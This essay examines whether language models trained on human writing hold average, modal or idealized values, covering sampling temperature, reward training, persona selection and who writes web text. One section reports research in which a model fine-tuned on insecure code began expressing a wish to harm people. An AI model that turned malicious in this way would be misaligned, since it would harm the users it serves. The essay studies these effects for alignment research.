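# Whether language models trained on human writing hold average, modal or idealized human values

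## What average, modal and idealized values would mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Its developer collects an enormous amount of writing by people who disagree about a great deal, and adjusts the program until it predicts well what comes next in any of it. AI assistants run on such models, and people ask them for advice, such as whether to report a colleague or what an adult child owes a difficult parent. The replies favor some answers over others, which raises the question of whose values they reflect.

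A model has average values if it gives the range of answers that people give, in the same proportions. It has modal values if it gives the most common answer nearly every time, however many people disagree. Idealized values would be better than the ones people actually have, and closer to what people profess than to how they live. All three coincide on many questions. For example, nearly everyone condemns cruelty to children and would still condemn it after any amount of thought. They differ where people disagree with each other, and where people don't live up to the values they profess.

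### How a model comes to give an answer

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers build an assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a document, such as a news article or a forum argument, continues from its opening. A model with only this training is called a base model. In post-training, the developer uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants. Post-training may use example answers, or ratings and rewards for the model's own answers.

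Both kinds of model answer a question by assigning a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. They do not look up a stored opinion. This process, called sampling, can produce different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature T, the model draws each option with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the option's probability at T = 1. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, and lower ones make the model more likely to choose the most probable option.

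Several groups of people influence a model's values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists them: the people whose web writing fills the training text, mostly without their knowledge; the annotators who label data and rank a model's answers; and the developers. Developers' values can enter even through the quality filter, the rule or classifier that selects which documents stay in the training text. A moral view in an assistant's reply may therefore come from the public's writing, a few hundred annotators, or a company's policy.

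### When a model holds a value

Saying that a model holds a value need not imply anything about an inner life. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone who values honesty, for example, counts it in an option's favour for its own sake. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, require a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows across many contexts. On either definition, a single answer is weak evidence that a model holds a value. Zhang and colleagues gave the same items five times each to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 at a low temperature. On a subjective task, predicting the emoji for a tweet, more than half the items received inconsistent answers.

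Researchers can observe a model's answers, the reasons it gives and the choices it makes. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares all three on the same scenarios. The model first rates whether each of ten basic values deserves encouragement when advising a user. It then writes the user an immediate reply, followed by another reply after four steps of written reasoning. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol in which a model first answers bare questions about which of two values matters more, covering every pair among 16 values. The model then chooses between courses of action in 3,000 dilemmas, where each course is supported by certain values. Each choice counts as a win for the values supporting the chosen course and a loss for those supporting the other. An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, converts these results into a second ranking to compare with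 the one from the direct questions. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam (2025) asked no questions about values and instead gave 30 everyday tasks to six models and 100 American crowdworkers. The values implicit in the models' work often differed from both the people's and one another's.

Economists have long known that stated and revealed preferences differ in people too. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), what people state tends to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while their choices reveal what they prefer under real constraints. A study that only gives a model a questionnaire is therefore biased towards finding idealized values. Comparing the model's answers with people's answers to the same questionnaire reduces this bias, but it still compares only stated values.

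There is also some doubt about whether the values belong to the model itself. Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, a character whose lines the model writes, and are wary of attributing them to the model. The tests above measure behaviour, so their results are the same on either view.

### One question, several predictions

Suppose everyone in a town receives an unexpected $100. Half give none of it to charity, 30% give $10 and 20% give $50. A researcher then asks a model many times how much of the $100 it would give.

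A model with average values answers $0 about half the time, $10 about 30% of the time and $50 about 20% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this goal distributional pluralism and write it as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), meaning that for a question x and a reference population g, the model gives each answer y about as often as the humans do. "Average" can also refer to the mean, which here is $13 (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 50). A model that answered $13 every time would be average only in this narrower sense, and nobody in the town gave that answer. A model with modal values almost always answers $0. A model with idealized values gives a higher figure, perhaps $50, and rarely answers $0, which would mean keeping all the money.

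The spread of a model's answers shows whether it matches the whole distribution of human answers, and where they cluster shows whether its values are modal or idealized. Wu and Bodhwani point out that answers should have little spread when the population agrees.

The population also needs to be specified. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model imitating them swaps the two probabilities. The model matches the overall human share of 0.5 but is badly wrong about both groups.

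### What "idealized" can mean

The least demanding sense of "idealized" concerns what people claim about themselves. If an interviewer asked the townspeople about the $100, the gifts they reported might average $20 instead of $13. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote in 1956 that people before an audience display the "officially accredited values of the society" more than their behaviour as a whole does (quoted in ReviseSociology's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, 2016). Survey researchers call it socially desirable responding when people give the answer that makes them look good instead of the accurate one. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, a page by a psychology group that has studied the subject for decades, separates impression management from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering answers. Training text presumably contains plenty of both,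 usually with no sign of which is which.

A different sense concerns what people think one should do. The townspeople might agree that a decent person would give $50 and admit that they gave nothing. Their answers would be accurate, even though the amount they endorse is far above what they gave. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, finds a related distinction in Adam Smith, who observed that people desire praise but also come to desire being worthy of it. A survey can record moral beliefs of this kind, since they are facts about the people who hold them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls finding out what morals people hold descriptive ethics, as distinct from normative ethics, which prescribes.

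In the most demanding sense, idealized values are what people would endorse if they had the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. Ideal-observer theories, one of two ways philosophers have developed this idea, apply it to right and wrong. Roderick Firth's 1952 version holds that calling something right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows all the non-ethical facts, and Firth wrote that any plausible description of one "will be a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that nobody could know how such a being would react, or see why its reactions should bind anyone. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter, whom people learn to imagine through long practice at seeing themselves as others do.

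Informed-preference theories apply the idea to what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers think satisfying just any preference makes someone better off, because people want things based on false information. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes the preferences people happen to have from informed preferences, which they are able to form with accurate information and considered judgment, and from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends theories based on informed preferences and thinks the critics have a case against those based on the other two.

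It is not obvious why people's hypothetical wishes should have authority over their actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) answers an objection by David Enoch, who compares improving people's desires to charging a watch's battery. Charging the battery makes sense because there is a correct time that does not depend on the watch. Improving desires seems, likewise, to presuppose a correct answer that does not depend on them, which leaves the desires no role in determining it. Sobel replies that information shows people what they are choosing, just as cleansing the palate between ice-cream flavours helps people compare them without knowing beforehand which one they ought to prefer. That seems right for ice cream, but it helps less with morality. As Gabriel (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, drawing on Hume, full information and sound reasoning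 about means are compatible with any end, including harming others.

Evidence that a model is idealized in either of the first two senses, self-presentation and moral belief, is not evidence that it holds the values people would endorse on reflection. Ben-Moshe distinguishes a society's own impartial spectator, who applies its standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts, from a universal one, who can judge the standards themselves. In a slaveholding society, the local spectator may weigh the interests of "all concerned" but count only slaveholders. A model that learned from that society's writing might sound more honourable than its citizens behaved, and might match their moral teaching exactly, but it would still defend slavery. Gabriel argues that because people can be mistaken in both what they do and what they believe, inference from human-generated data cannot by itself settle which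 values AI should have.

Consistency does not help much either. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a survey on the value of cleaner water and checked the answers against economic theory, such as whether demand fell as the price rose. The models' results differed sharply, but a model can pass these tests with coherent answers that are incorrect. Fumagalli's informed preferences are a more promising basis for a test because real people can form them. A researcher could give people accurate information and time to deliberate, then check whether a model's answers are closer to their views after deliberation than to their views before it.

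The literature does not always distinguish these senses. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, and they describe advanced models as converging on an "idealized value core", by which they mean a socially endorsed extreme. But they measured the models' positions relative to human respondents. Most of the large closed models are nearest to the rarest of five human types, which makes up 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. This is good evidence that the models are not average, but it does not establish that their position is anyone's ideal, and a high score for power would be odd in an ideal.

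A developer can also aim for reflective endorsement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a crucial role in training its Claude models, says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals it sets out. Such stated aims are evidence of what a company wants.

### Counting people and counting words

Even average values, the simplest of the three candidates, could mean the average across people or the average across the text a model is trained on. Suppose a community of 100 people is divided between view A and view B, and everyone writes what they believe. Ten of them write 80% of the text, in equal shares, and eight of those ten hold A. The other 90 write the remaining 20%, also in equal shares, and 27 of them hold A. Then 35% of the people hold A, but they write 70% of the text.

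A has 8 + 27 = 35 supporters among the 100 people, but 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 of the text, because each of the ten prolific writers counts as much as 36 of the others. In the text-weighted population, each person counts in proportion to how many of their words are kept in the training text, so a majority supports A even though most people in the community do not.

| Kind of model | Answers to 100 repetitions of the question |
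|---|---|
| Average, counting people | A about 35 times, B about 65 |
| Modal, counting people | B every time |
| Average, counting text | A about 70 times, B about 30 |
| Modal, counting text | A every time |

The table has no row for an idealized model because these numbers don't show which view people would be proud to claim, think right or endorse on reflection.

The example also shows how one kind of model could easily be mistaken for another. Suppose the model learns the text's proportions perfectly and answers with a single word. At a temperature of 1 it answers A 70% of the time. By the formula above, that rises to 84% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. An observer who knows that only 35% of the community holds A, and who sees the model choose A almost every time, might well conclude that the model has improved on common opinion. In fact it chooses A so often because ten people wrote a great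 deal of the text and the temperature was set low. Filtering the text for quality before training can have a similar effect. If the filter discarded everything the other 90 people wrote, A's share of the text would rise to 80%.

### Knowing what people think and answering as they do

A model may have learned that 35% of the community holds A without ever giving A in 35% of its answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of getting survey results from a model. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers add up the answers. In their version, the model gives free-text interview replies, and a second model sorts them into the survey's answer categories. In estimation, the researchers ask the model directly what percentage of people would choose each answer.

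A model can estimate a community's values accurately and still emulate its members poorly. Asked to estimate, it might return "35% A, 65% B", which is exactly right, and then choose A in 70 of 100 interviews when answering as a member of that community. The two results are compatible, just as a pollster can know the support for a measure to the nearest percentage point and still vote against it. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models were the better emulators and post-trained models were mostly the better estimators, so the choice of method can decide which kind of model looks more representative.

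A third method is to ask the assistant for its own view, without telling it to play anyone, and this answer may differ from the other two. An assistant could correctly report that half the town gave nothing to charity, play a townsman who kept the whole $100, and still advise the next user to give $50.

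## What learning to predict text should do to values

In pre-training, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training program assigns a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word the author wrote. The penalty is close to zero when q is close to 1 and large when q is close to zero. The average penalty over the training text is the cross-entropy, and pre-training adjusts the model to make this average as small as possible. This procedure has definite consequences for the model's values, although no step in it refers to values.

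### Why a good predictor copies the text's proportions

Suppose that 70% of the answers to some question in the training text are A and 30% are B, as in the community where ten prolific writers outweighed everyone else. If the model gives A the probability q, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = 0.7. The same holds for any number of answers: the penalty is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the text does. Other policies cost more (the figures use natural logarithms):

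| Probability given to A | What the figure matches | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | The share of people who hold A | 0.86 |
| 50% | No preference either way | 0.69 |
| 70% | A's share of the text | 0.61 |
| 99% | Almost always the most common answer | 1.39 |

Pre-training thus discourages modal values even more strongly than it discourages counting people fairly. A model that is nearly certain of A receives a penalty of 4.6 whenever the author wrote B, which happens 30% of the time.

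Strictly, an opinion's weight depends on how often it appears in the text as an answer to the question. Someone who repeats an opinion in fifty posts counts fifty times, and so does someone whose single post has been copied by fifty websites. People who never write about the question don't count at all.

### Many sets of values, with context choosing among them

The proportions a model learns depend on the preceding text. If the ten prolific writers publish newspaper columns and the others post on a forum, a good predictor gives A 80% of the time after a column's headline and 30% of the time after the opening of a forum post. It gives A 70% of the time only when the context doesn't indicate the source. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* as f(y | x) = Σ g(i | x) f_i(y | x). The probability of a continuation y is a weighted average of the individual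 writers' probabilities f_i(y | x), where writer i's weight g(i | x) is the probability that a text beginning with x is theirs.

Context also includes what the writer has already said. Suppose a second question also divides the text 70/30, and everyone who takes the majority side on one question takes it on the other. A model with a single averaged view would answer the questions independently and give a mixed pair 42% of the time, although no writer does. A model that infers the writer's camp from the first answer avoids this mistake, which halves its total penalty for the two questions from 1.22 to 0.61. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because they persist, inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict.

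A base model should therefore hold many sets of values and no overall view of its own. This makes it hard to ask the model a neutral question, because even a bare survey item is a context. It resembles some documents, such as questionnaires and exam papers, much more than others. The model's answer reflects what usually follows such an item in those documents.

### What temperature does to a majority

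A temperature of T raises the odds of A against B to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 it squares them, from 2.3 to 5.4, which is why A's share rose from 70% to 84% in the example of the ten prolific writers. A narrower majority needs a much lower temperature to become near-unanimous. A 51/49 split becomes only 55/45 at T = 0.2 but 98/2 at T = 0.01, and at zero the model gives the majority answer every time. Lowering the temperature can thus turn average values into modal ones without changing what the model has learned.

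Models apply temperature to each word, not to whole opinions, so lowering it doesn't always favor the more common opinion. Suppose 60% of the text supports A, in three equally common wordings that begin with different words, and 40% supports B in one fixed wording. The four possible first words then have probabilities of 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%. At T = 1, the model produces A 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, the three A openings have a combined weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 against 0.16 for B, so A's share falls to 43%. Near zero, the model almost always produces B. A low temperature can therefore favor a slogan over a more common view that people put in their own words.

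### How a modest reward can overturn a majority

Post-training on example answers usually minimizes cross-entropy again, so the model should reproduce the mix of views in the examples. The assistant's answers will nearly all express the same view if the people writing the examples follow one guideline, but should reflect any disagreement among them. In support of this, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that such training had no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output, and could increase or decrease its variety to bring it closer to that of the examples.

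Training on rewards works differently. The developer gives each answer a score r(a), often from a second model that imitates human raters, and adjusts the assistant to earn a high average score. To stop it from drifting too far from the original model, the developer subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result in a few lines. Differentiating with respect to the new probability of an answer, with the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives

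r(a) − β(log(new p(a) / old p(a)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that enforces the condition. Rearranging gives

new p(a) ∝ old p(a) × exp(r(a)/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this solution is unique. Physicists call its form the Boltzmann distribution.

If B scores one point more than A and β = 0.5, the reward multiplies B's weight by e² ≈ 7.4, so the weights become 0.7 for A and 0.3 × 7.4 ≈ 2.2 for B. A falls from 70% of answers to about 24%. An advantage of 0.42 points (0.5 × log(0.7/0.3)) would make the two views equally common. With β = 0.1, the same one-point advantage leaves A with about one answer in ten thousand. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress this exponential effect in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and point out that answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio however weak the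 penalty is. Where raters have no preference between A and B, the assistant should therefore express them in the same proportions as the training text.

Researchers disagree about why models often give less varied answers after reward training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts two directions of the KL divergence. Training on examples minimizes the direction that makes a model cover every common answer, while reward training minimizes the one that lets it settle on a few. GX-Chen and colleagues think this intuition is misleading, because the reward and the KL penalty together already define a target that may be concentrated on one answer. Their explanation seems better for questions with only a few possible answers. A model that can represent any split between A and B will reach the same target in either direction, so the result depends on the target's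 shape. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure toward less variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only opposes.

Raters can also make a model's most probable answers more probable. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text. If their scores include a bonus of α log p(a), which is higher for more probable answers, the formula gives new p(a) ∝ old p(a)^(1 + α/β). This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α = β, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16 even when the user samples at T = 1. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the new ratings would have the same bias. The finding concerns familiar text in general, though, and annotators may not favour familiar moral views to the same degree.

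The formula does not determine which values the model ends up with. Raters who prefer the familiar answer produce modal values, while raters who reward what they think a decent person should say produce values that are idealized in the sense of reflecting moral beliefs. The latter can do so even if most of the training text expresses different values.

### When a model outdoes everyone it learned from

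*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) investigates when a model trained without rewards can do better than its sources. It defines transcendence as achieving a higher average score on a task than the best single expert whose answers the model learned from. In the paper's idealized setting, an expert chosen at random answers each question, and the model learns the resulting distribution of answers perfectly.

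Their first result is negative. The model's distribution is the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, and an average can't exceed its largest member. Lowering the temperature can change this. Near zero, the model gives whichever answer the experts together make most probable, which amounts to a majority vote. The theorem says that if this vote beats the best expert, the model does too at every temperature below some threshold, and that otherwise no such threshold exists. (The paper's formula for temperature differs from the standard one, but both select the most probable answer in the limit.)

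For example, suppose two experts face questions with four possible answers. Each knows the answers to a different half of the questions and guesses on the rest, so each scores 62.5%. Averaged across the two experts, the correct answer to any question has a probability of 62.5% and each wrong answer has 12.5%. A model that learns these averages also scores 62.5% at a temperature of 1, but it scores 89% at 0.5 and 100% near zero. Lowering the temperature helps because the wrong guesses are spread over three answers, while one expert always knows the correct one. If both experts had believed the same falsehood, a temperature near zero would have made the model repeat it every time.

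Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. Using about a billion human games from the website Lichess, they trained small models to predict the next move from written game records. The models never saw the rules or the players' ratings. Each model learned only from players rated below a cap, and the researchers measured its strength over 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

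The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of the blunders. The researchers suggest that the third model failed because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. Moves in the data with the highest cap were also less varied, which fits this explanation, although three models are a small sample.

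Abreu and colleagues produced a larger effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from all of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. They warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may not help.

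### Whether this could work for morals

The result can carry over to morals only if there is a standard of correctness, like the one the rules provide in chess. Someone who thinks that moral judgments cannot be correct or incorrect cannot say what it would mean for a model to transcend its sources morally. But the standard could be what people would conclude with accurate information and time to deliberate, rather than a moral fact independent of people. Their everyday opinions might then be noisy versions of their considered ones.

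People's errors would also have to differ, and some moral errors probably do. Suppose ten farmers share a stream. When asked how to divide the water, each farmer says 70% of the time that their own field should get the most, and 30% of the time that the shares should be equal. Equal shares gets 30% of the pooled answers, while each farmer's own claim gets only 7%. A model that learned from these answers would choose equal shares 65% of the time at a sampling temperature of 0.5, and always as the temperature nears zero. It would be more impartial than any of the farmers, and its values would be both modal and idealized.

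But if all ten farmers forget the village downstream, the pooled answers will omit it too, and a low temperature only makes the omission more certain. In many of the worst moral errors in history, a whole society, or at least everyone in it who could publish, shared an interest in ignoring some group of people. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, has the same weakness because it assumes that voters make their errors independently.

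Abreu and colleagues show that a model can also improve on its sources if experts write mainly about what they know, since the context then gives more weight to better-informed writers. For two experts, the one who is better on a given question must also tend to write more about it. That may hold for nurses writing about the care of the dying, but it is doubtful for public controversies, where people also write because they have strong feelings.

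Models can also combine what different people know. In the same study, the researchers test whether a model can answer questions that require one fact from each of two experts. Similarly, a model might combine one writer's evidence that an animal feels pain with another's argument against causing needless pain, and reach a moral conclusion that neither wrote down. This could correct even an error that everyone shares, but only if the training text already contains the necessary evidence and arguments.

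### The assistant as a selected character

The reward formula treats each question separately, so rewarding B over A changes only how often the model gives A and B. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, training on one subject can also change answers about different ones. They argue that a model learns a distribution over personas in pre-training, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training serves as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. When the developer trains the model to give reply y to message x, personas that would have given that reply gain weight and the others lose it. The new weight of a persona c is proportional to its old weight times P(y | x, c), which is Bayes' rule.

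Suppose 10% of the characters a model can imitate are conscientious professionals. View B is held by 75% of the professionals and 25% of the other characters, so its overall share is 30%. The developer then trains the model on patient, accurate answers to questions about plumbing. Professionals would give such an answer 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. After two independent examples, the professionals' weight rises from 10% to 90% and B's share rises from 30% to 70%, even though neither example mentioned A or B. With more examples, B's share approaches 75%, its share among professionals.

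On this account, the Assistant's values are those of the kind of character who would talk as it does, rather than an average or mode of the text. They therefore depend on how writers portray such characters, not on how the real people behave. Professionals in the training text include doctors in novels and the people who write codes of conduct. If these portrayals are flattering, the selected character will have idealized values even if no rater asked for them.

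Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behavior more broadly. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people. Another model learned to use archaic names for birds and began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. When the user's message explicitly asked for insecure code, training on that code no longer made the model broadly malicious, presumably because writing bad code on request is little evidence about someone's character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that the traits of human characters could transfer to the Assistant even when the experiments used only third-person stories, which contain no direct evidence about the Assistant.

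Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction in a model's internal activity with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human types. The same direction exists before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked similar directions, for traits such as "evil", through 17 stages of OLMo-3's pre-training and found that they appeared early and remained stable. OLMo-3 is an openly documented 7-billion-parameter model. These findings make it more plausible that post-training selects among characters the model already has, but they don't show that it does nothing else.

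One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect what a post-trained model writes even when it is writing as the user. The researchers started a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, and had the model continue it. When heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Marks and colleagues conclude that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor, even of a carefully chosen character. This is also a problem for surveys that use a model to emulate respondents, because a post-trained model playing a respondent may answer partly as the Assistant. That would help explain why base models are better at emulating respondents.

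A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues raised a serious objection to the evidence from insecure code, arguing that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the model had stayed friendly, the theory's defenders could have said that it had correctly inferred a well-meaning but poor programmer. One of the post's authors answered that the training examples did not look accidental, since by his estimate about a sixth of them added an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. He added that the model should be compared with how it behaved before the training, so even a small rise in malice is evidence. The commenter admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The defence seems right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has used the theory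 to predict its size. The commenter also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which is a reasonable request.

Others doubted that selection describes every assistant. One suggested that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that some users became unhealthily attached to, had learned ways of holding people's attention that probably had no precedent in the training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a version of the theory in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. Such an Assistant could have a doctor's values about confidentiality and a salesman's about persuasion, so a test on one topic would reveal little about its values on another. Marks and colleagues allow for some of this, since they claim only that post-training yields a distribution over Assistant personas, which the conversation narrows further.

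One commenter expected heavier reward training to gradually distort the Assistant's character and make the model quite different from a text predictor. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even if the theory is right, the Assistant's values probably would not develop as people's would on reflection. People revise their values by living with them and trying to make them consistent, whereas an assistant changes through rewards for solving programming and mathematics problems. The training text also contains no real superintelligence for the model to imitate. A commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either, so assistants should be compared with people enhanced by a specific method rather than an unspecified ideal one. This reply weakens the claim that assistants would do worse than people, but it gives no reason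 to think that a character selected for its good conduct now would arrive at the values people would endorse on reflection.

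## Who writes the training text and what the filters keep

In the example of the ten prolific writers, a tenth of the community wrote 80% of the text. Real websites are about as uneven. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted the comments people wrote on Reddit, a large network of discussion forums, in each month of 2021. About 10 million people commented in a typical month. Half of them wrote a single comment, while the most active 20% wrote 84% of the total, compared with 82% in the invented community.

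### How few people write most of it

Commenting is more unequal in Reddit's larger forums. A forum with U commenters gets roughly U + 0.33 × U^1.27 comments a month, or about 3 per person in a forum of 1,000 and about 8 in a forum of 100,000. Most of the extra comments come from a small core of users. The pattern disappeared when Machado and colleagues simulated forums by random draws, which suggests that large forums don't have more very active people simply by chance.

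*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that more than 15 million registered users have edited the English Wikipedia. Most of them made few edits. *Teams without teams* (2026) covers 10.4 million human edits to its medical articles by nearly two million editors. About two-thirds of these editors made one edit, and more than 90% made five or fewer. Even if everyone who made two to five edits made five, the remaining editors, less than 10% of the total, must have made at least 60% of the edits.

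*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) measures how unequally edits are spread among editors. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone makes the same number of edits and close to 1 when one person makes nearly all of them. The coefficient for each month's edits to English articles has stayed at about 0.8 since 2005, the value a community would have if 10% of its members made 90% of the edits. The share of edits made by the most active 1% has grown.

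Edit counts can overstate what the most active editors contribute to the finished text. In *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), which covers more than 150 language editions, a small group of editors dominated every genre examined. Other editors were more likely to undo that group's work in articles on conspiracy theories and controversies, and less likely to do so in articles on cooking and science.

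On X, formerly Twitter, the inequality seems to be greater still. Pew Research Center's *One-quarter of users produce the vast majority of tweets from U.S. adults* gives the main result in its title. Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users* (2024) puts that majority at 97% of tweets in 2021, but attributes them to the top 20% of users. Authorship is less concentrated for Community Notes, which volunteers write to add context to other people's posts on X. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the top 1% of authors wrote 28% of the notes and the top 10% wrote 58%.

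Some publishers also contribute far more text than others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of the collection that OpenAI built for GPT-2 from pages linked in popular Reddit posts. They found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supply the most, at 1.5% each.

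Concentration alone does not give a text unrepresentative values. Let w be the amount a person writes, and let a be 1 if the person holds view A and 0 otherwise. The share of the text that supports A then exceeds the share of people who hold it by

Cov(w, a) / mean(w).

If prolific and occasional writers hold A equally often, the covariance is zero, and the text has the right proportions even if a few people write most of it.

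These groups of writers are large enough that chance alone is unlikely to make them very unrepresentative. For Community Notes, the squares of the authors' shares of the collection sum to about 0.00088, the same as if 1,140 authors (1/0.00088) had contributed equally. A random sample of 1,140 people would estimate the popularity of an opinion to within about three percentage points, but the prolific writers are not a random sample.

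### Who the writers are

Wikipedia's editors are mostly men. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 80% of editors worldwide identified as men and 14% as women. In the United States, 3% of editors are Black, compared with 14% of the population, and 3% are Hispanic, compared with nearly 20% of the population. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper about Wikipedia, reported a somewhat more even split between men and women in another survey, but did not weight the answers.

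Figures on education and country are much older. *The Wikipedia Studies the Sociology of Wikipedians* summarizes a 2011 survey by the foundation, in which 71% of editors had a university degree. The most common countries of residence were the United States (20%), Germany (12%) and Russia (7%).

The recent figures for Reddit and X describe users, many of whom never write anything. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that about 40% of American adults with a college degree use Reddit, compared with 15% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Roughly half of adults under 30 use it, according to Axios' article on the same survey, *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025). Daily use of X differs little by education, but it is more common among men (15%) than women (6%), and among adults under 30 (18%) than those over 64 (4%).

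On the video site TikTok, Pew found no significant differences by gender, party or education in the share of users who had ever posted, according to Marketing Brew. But that result doesn't cover how much people post, so the heaviest posters could still differ from users as a whole.

A narrower group of people writes books and news. Books3 is a collection of copyrighted e-books that appears to come from a file-sharing network. Gururangan and colleagues report that its most common authors are American and British writers, especially of romances, mysteries and children's books. They also cite a finding that racial minorities made up 37% of the American population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff.

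Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men hold some moral view, so that half the population does. Among writers with Wikipedia's ratio of men to women, 43% would hold it, so a 20-point disagreement between the sexes, which is large, would shift the average by 7 points. Skews in age, education and country may add to this shift or partly cancel it. Demographic figures also miss some of the link between people's values and how much they write, because two graduates of the same age and sex may differ in the convictions that lead one of them to write 500 comments a month. Encyclopedia editors are not supposed to include their own opinions, so their values probably show less in the text than those of forum users do.

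### How a quality filter chooses

Wikipedia's articles are a small part of a large training corpus. The English edition has a little over 5 billion words, whereas *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) rated the quality of a corpus of 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Wikipedia has had more influence as a standard for selecting the rest of the text.

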